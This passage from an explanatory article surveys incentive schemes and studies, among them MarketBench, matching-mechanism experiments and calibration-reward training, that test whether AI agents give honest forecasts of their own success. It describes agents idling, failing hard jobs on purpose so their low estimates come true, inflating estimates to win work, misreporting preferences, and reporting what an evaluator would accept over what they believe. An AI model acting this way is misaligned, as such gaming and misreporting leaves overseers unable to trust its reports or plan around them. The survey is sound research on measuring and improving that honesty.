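Weitzman pointed out that the scheme could also get contractors to give honest cost estimates. For an agent's running time, the overseer could deduct 2 points for every minute the agent forecasts, give back 1 for every minute it saves, and deduct 5 for every minute it overruns. The formula gives (5 − 2)/(5 − 1), so the best forecast is again the 75th percentile. But the agent no longer gains by idling. If it forecasts 40 minutes, it loses 60 points by stopping after 20 and 80 points by waiting until the 40 minutes are up. The scheme is equivalent to a quantile score plus a penalty for every minute used.

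Weitzman suggested setting the three amounts by what a promised unit, an unexpected unit and a missing unit are worth to the planner. He warned that the scheme didn't fully solve the problem that planners tend to base future targets on recent results, so an enterprise that does conspicuously well can expect a harder target later. The reform fixed its terms for a five-year plan, which only made the harder target come later. An overseer who cuts an agent's next budget whenever it finishes early gives it the same reason to work slowly. In *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, a comment on Weitzman's paper, Snowberger (1977) began to analyse this problem with a two-period version of the model. Weitzman had only sporadic reports of how well the reform worked, some of them about enterprises that had trouble understanding it, and he reserved judgment.

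### Contract menus in regulation

Regulators who set prices for monopolies also depend on cost forecasts from companies that know more than they do. One solution is to offer a menu of contracts and let the company's choice reveal its forecast. In this invented menu, a company shares any saving or overspend with its customers:

| | Allowance | Company's share of savings and overspends | Fixed bonus | Profit if cost is $95m | Profit if cost is $115m |
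|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost contract | $100m | 50% | $3.5m | $6m | −$4m |
| High-cost contract | $110m | 20% | none | $3m | −$1m |

A company that expects to spend $95 million does better with the first contract, and one that expects to spend $115 million does better with the second. A company that claims high costs gets a bigger allowance but a smaller share of any saving. Under each contract, profit changes by a fixed amount per dollar spent, so the company's choice depends only on its average expected cost. Weitzman's scheme instead elicits a percentile.

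Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, used a version of this menu, called the Information Quality Incentive, when it set what network companies could charge. According to the trade magazine Utility Week, companies whose business plans weren't approved at the first assessment had to resubmit them. Ofgem set a benchmark by combining their plans with its own cost estimates, which it gave more weight. The share of savings that a company could keep depended on how far its forecast was from the benchmark. A company could therefore raise its benchmark by forecasting high costs, and the menu's terms had to offset that incentive too.

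The results were disappointing. The consultancy CEPA (2018) reviewed the first round of price controls and found that the way Ofgem had implemented them contributed materially to the companies' added returns. CEPA's finding covers the price controls as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the incentive contributed. Ofgem (2018) put the incentive's role under review, and Utility Week later reported that the regulator planned to drop it for the next round, saying it had failed. A menu that makes honesty profitable in theory can still work poorly in practice, even with well-advised companies that have every reason to study its terms.

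### How risk aversion breaks a proper rule

Under a proper scoring rule, an honest estimate earns the highest score on average, but an agent may care about more than the average. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who earns 100 × (1 − squared error) and believes that a project has a 0.75 chance of success. Stating 0.75 pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. Stating 0.50 pays 75 whether the project succeeds or fails. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will state 0.50 to get the certain 75.

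Risk-averse forecasters therefore report probabilities closer to 0.50 than they believe, which can look like underconfidence or overconfidence. An equally cautious agent with a 0.25 chance of success would also state 0.50, so on a batch of hard jobs its caution would look like inflated estimates. This matters because the models in the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues chose as if they were risk-averse.

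An overseer who knows how the agent values money can adjust the payments so that honesty is best again. If she doesn't know this, she can pay in chances of winning a fixed prize. Stating 0.75 would then give the analyst an 81.25% chance of the prize, and stating 0.50 a 75% chance. The analyst either wins the prize or doesn't, so even a very cautious one prefers the better chance. With ordinary payments, the overseer can't get exact probabilities from agents when she doesn't know how cautious they are. Liu and Saona prove that scoring rules that are proper for every degree of risk aversion can do little more than reveal which outcome the agent thinks is more likely.

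They also consider an agent that has to do research that takes effort before it can forecast well, as a coding agent does when it reads the code first. If payments can't exceed a fixed limit, one of the rules that best motivate this research pays, for a given outcome, one amount for any report above the agent's starting belief and another for any report below it. An agent that starts at 0.50 and learns that its chance is 0.70 would then earn the same whether it reported 0.70 or 0.90. A rule that best motivates research may therefore give the agent no reason to report precisely what it found.

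### MarketBench

*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, April 2026) tested whether AI agents can predict their own performance well enough to bid for work. It covered six models and 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in open-source Python projects. Before attempting a task, each model read the problem and the commands for checking a solution, then forecast its chance of completing the task in one attempt and the total tokens it would use.

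| | Mean stated chance | Success rate | Brier skill | Forecast tokens | Actual tokens | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | +0.060 | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | +0.018 | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.9% | 80.6% | −0.111 | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | −0.195 | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% |
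| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | −0.111 | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | −0.305 | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% |

Brier skill compares a model's forecasts with always stating the overall success rate, and a positive score means the model's forecasts were more accurate. Only the two Claude models beat that constant forecast, and only slightly. Gemini was overconfident and the GPT models were underconfident, which is unusual among the studies of coding agents. All six models underestimated their token use.

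Some of the underconfidence may come from the question, which asked the models to forecast a single attempt. The success rates come from runs in which they could use a command line, run tests and revise their work. On a 50-task subset, GPT-5.2 solved 74% of tasks in that environment, but only 48% in a plainer one where it could only submit a patch, even with a second try. Its average forecast of 63% looks too high compared with the 48%. A model that had the plainer environment in mind would also have expected to use fewer tokens.

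### What a wrong forecast costs a bidder

Fradkin and Krishnan then turned each forecast into a bid. An agent that bids for a job is paid only if it succeeds, and pays a penalty if it fails, so the lowest price at which it breaks even is

$$\text{bid} = \frac{\text{running cost} + \text{penalty}\times(1-p)}{p}$$

where *p* is its chance of success. Each auction had one bidder and a secret reserve price, equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1. If the bid was below the reserve, the agent won the job and would earn the reserve price for a success. The bid decides whether the agent wins but not what it earns, so bidding the true break-even price is the best strategy.

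Suppose a job costs $0.10 to run, a failure costs $2, and the agent's true chance of success is 0.80.

| Chance the agent states | Its bid | Auctions it wins | Expected profit per auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | $1.00 | none | $0 |
| 0.80 | $0.625 | 37.5% | $0.056 |
| 0.90 | $0.333 | 67% | $0.022 |
| 0.93 | $0.258 | 74% | $0.002 |
| 0.95 | $0.211 | 79% | −$0.012 |

An agent that gives an estimate of 0.93 wins twice as many jobs as an honest one but loses almost all its profit, because the extra jobs cost more than they pay on average. Understating by 0.10 is just as bad, because the agent wins no jobs. GPT-5.2 was in a similar position, winning 5.4% of its auctions. It made $0.006 per task, but would have made $0.385 if it had known exactly which tasks it could solve.

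Gemini bid most aggressively and made the largest reported profit, $0.303 per task, which is hard to reconcile with the stated rules. With a $2 penalty, a bidder that states 0.93 on every task and succeeds 81% of the time should earn only about $0.06, even with no running costs. The simulation may not have charged the full penalty when calculating actual profits, so the forecasts and win rates are more reliable evidence than the profits.

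An agent that understands this auction and wants the profit has no reason to inflate its estimate. If it does so anyway, the likely cause is honest error or a trained habit. MarketBench can't directly show whether models inflate their estimates under this incentive, because they never saw the auction. Fradkin and Krishnan calculated the bids from forecasts that the models weren't rewarded for, and measured the losses caused by poor self-knowledge.

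### Showing agents their own records

In a follow-up, each model first read a short summary of its results on the other tasks. The summary gave the model's success rate, the average chance of success it had stated, the typical ratio of its actual token use to its forecast and, where there was enough data, its results on the same software project.

Across the six models, the average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual rate of 79.0%, and ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.062. But the forecasts were still slightly worse than always stating the overall success rate, and the average auction profit fell from $0.085 to $0.082. Like recalibration, the summary corrected the overall level of the forecasts but did little to help the models predict which tasks they would fail. The median token forecast rose only from 19% to 25% of actual use, although the summary gave each model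 its usual shortfall.

Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a live market in which the six models named their own prices and chances of success, and software gave each of 50 tasks to the bidder with the best score. The market solved 29 tasks, while GPT-5.2 working alone in the same environment solved 24. When they ran the market again, it solved 23, partly because Gemini's aggressive bids won tasks that other models would have done better. When a single model assigned the tasks instead, the group solved 27, and a market whose bidders had seen their past records solved 28. Two runs of the same market differed by six tasks, so none of these differences between setups means much. The market wasn't a clean test of honesty either, because stating a high chance of success helped a bidder win.

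### Whether models respond to honest rules

The best evidence that models respond to such rules comes from *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, a June 2026 study of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five agents ranked five places, such as jobs or schools, and a set procedure assigned the agents to places. Each agent's prompt gave its true preferences and everyone else's, so the researchers could see every misreport.

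The procedures differed in whether an agent could gain by misreporting its preferences. The Boston procedure makes places final in each round, so an agent that ranks a popular school first and is rejected may find its second choice already full. It can therefore sometimes do better by ranking a safer school first. Under deferred acceptance, every place stays provisional until the end, so an agent can't do worse by ranking schools honestly. The same is true of random serial dictatorship, where agents choose in a random order and each gets the best place left on its list.

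The agents were almost always honest under the last two procedures but often misreported under the Boston one, where their misreports usually benefited them. On two sets of preferences that researchers had also used with people, the agents ranked honestly 95% of the time under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55% for people.

A fourth procedure, in which agents trade their priorities, also makes honesty the best strategy, but Gemini was typically honest only 70% to 90% of the time. It gained nothing by misreporting, so it had probably misjudged the rules. Agents were also slightly less truthful when the places were described as jobs rather than as schools or nurseries, though the rules were identical. Their reasoning sometimes named the procedure and its best strategy, which the prompts hadn't mentioned. Some of the honesty may therefore come from textbooks in the training data, which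 wouldn't cover a payment rule that an overseer had invented.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, August 2026) found a sharper difference between models in an auction. Three agents had different private values for an item, such as 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, which makes bidding one's true value the best strategy. In 30 trials, the winning Llama 4 Scout agent bid exactly 90 every time. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B bid its exact value once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

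The smaller model's bids don't look strategic. They averaged less than one unit below its true value, and each would have won against a rival bid of 65 at the same price. The agent with the highest value won in all 30 trials for both models, so the outcomes alone would have shown no difference between them. Llama 4 Scout had also looked untruthful in an early run, because the software read the first number in each answer as the bid when the bid was the last number.

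Both studies gave the agents the private facts they then reported, so the agents couldn't be mistaken about them. There is less evidence on real self-estimates, though in the selection experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a penalty for inaccuracy reduced how much agents inflated theirs.

An overseer could borrow the matching study's design by using two payments on the same jobs, one that rewards honesty and one that doesn't. An agent that believes its chance of success is 0.60 should state 1.00 under the linear payment and return to 0.60 under the Brier payment. An agent that does both understands the payments and cares about them, so any overconfidence that remains under the Brier payment is probably error. An agent that states 0.90 under both may be ignoring the payments, and its honesty under the Brier payment remains untested. None of these studies tried this with self-estimates.

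### Training with calibration rewards

Points promised in a prompt are only text, and a language model may misread them or have no reason to pursue them. In reinforcement learning, rewards change the model itself, whether or not it understands the scoring rule or aims for a high score.

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, an ACL conference paper, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small tool-using agents this way. They first measured how tools affect confidence by comparing three versions of Qwen2.5-3B: one without tools, one prompted to use them, and one trained to use them with rewards only for correct answers. They compared average confidence on the questions that all three versions got wrong.

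| | No tools | Prompted to use tools | Trained to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, Natural Questions | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Web search, HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Running code, AIME 2024 | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| Running code, AIME 2025 | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| Running code, MATH-500 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because a faulty program often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns some text, which the model treats as a sign that it has found the answer. If so, the overconfidence is an honest error caused by misleading feedback. But the search questions were factual and the code questions were mathematical, so the subject may explain some of the difference. The model also solved fewer MATH-500 problems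 when prompted to use code than it did without tools (49% against 63%), and it may have become less confident because it was doing worse.

The researchers then added a reward for calibration. An existing method gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. It is a proper rule, but with Qwen2.5-3B it had an unwelcome effect:

| Training reward | Correct, familiar questions | ECE | AUROC | Correct, new questions | ECE | AUROC |
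|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.702 |
| Minus the full Brier score | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.983 |
| Minus a third of the Brier score | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 | 35.8% | 0.203 | 0.740 |
| Separate rewards for right and wrong | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.763 |

With the full Brier score, the agent became almost perfectly calibrated on new questions but got far fewer right. An honest agent with a chance *p* of being correct expects a reward of *p*², so raising its chance from 0.10 to 0.20 adds only 0.03 to that reward. It therefore loses little reward by giving up on a hard question and stating zero confidence. Training can thus teach an agent to make its low estimates come true, much like the agent described earlier that fails jobs on purpose.

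The new method in the last row makes sure that every correct answer earns more than any wrong one. A correct answer with stated confidence *q* earns $1 + \beta_1(1-(1-q)^2)$, and a wrong one loses $\beta_2 q^2$. The agent's best report is then

$$q = \frac{\beta_1 p}{\beta_1 p + \beta_2(1-p)}$$

which equals *p* only if the two weights are the same. If $\beta_1$ were twice $\beta_2$, an agent with a 0.60 chance of being right would do best by stating 0.75, and training would instil exactly the kind of habit that the method is supposed to remove. A developer who tunes the two weights separately should check for this.

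A general lowering of confidence would not have raised AUROC, so the gain reflects more than that. The calibration gain also carried over from a fixed copy of Wikipedia to live web search. For a separate agent trained on mathematics with code, ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500 but only from 0.692 to 0.573 on the harder AIME 2024 problems. All the models had 3 to 7 billion parameters, and they stated confidence in answers they had already produced, which is easier than forecasting the outcome of a job that hasn't started.

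An agent that is better calibrated after training may have learned to judge its answers better, or to report a judgment it already had, so the improvement doesn't show whether its earlier estimates were honest. Running the incentive test before and after training would help distinguish the two, since better judgment alone wouldn't stop the agent's estimates from changing with the reward.

### Whether trained honesty carries over

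Feedback on behaviour can't guarantee that an agent trained on scored estimates will stay honest when nobody is scoring, even if all the feedback during training is correct. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* by comparing an agent that reports what it believes with one that reports whatever the evaluator would mark as correct. As long as the evaluator is always right, the two agents give the same answers and earn the same rewards, so training can't favour the honest one. Their answers differ on questions that the evaluator can't check.

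For the login bug, the evaluator might be a set of automated tests. An agent trained against them could learn to report its chance of passing the tests, which may be 0.90, even when it believes its chance of fixing the fault is 0.60. On every scored job where the tests were adequate, those two chances would have been equal. The theorem rules out certainty but doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. It also applies only to methods that judge an agent by its behaviour, so a method that examined the model's internal states could in principle do better.

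The transfer results from Xuan and colleagues are inconclusive because every question had a checkable answer and no version of the test rewarded the agent for sounding sure. In a harder test, researchers would tell an agent trained on calibration rewards that the job goes to whichever agent gives the highest estimate and that nobody will score the result, but they would score it anyway.
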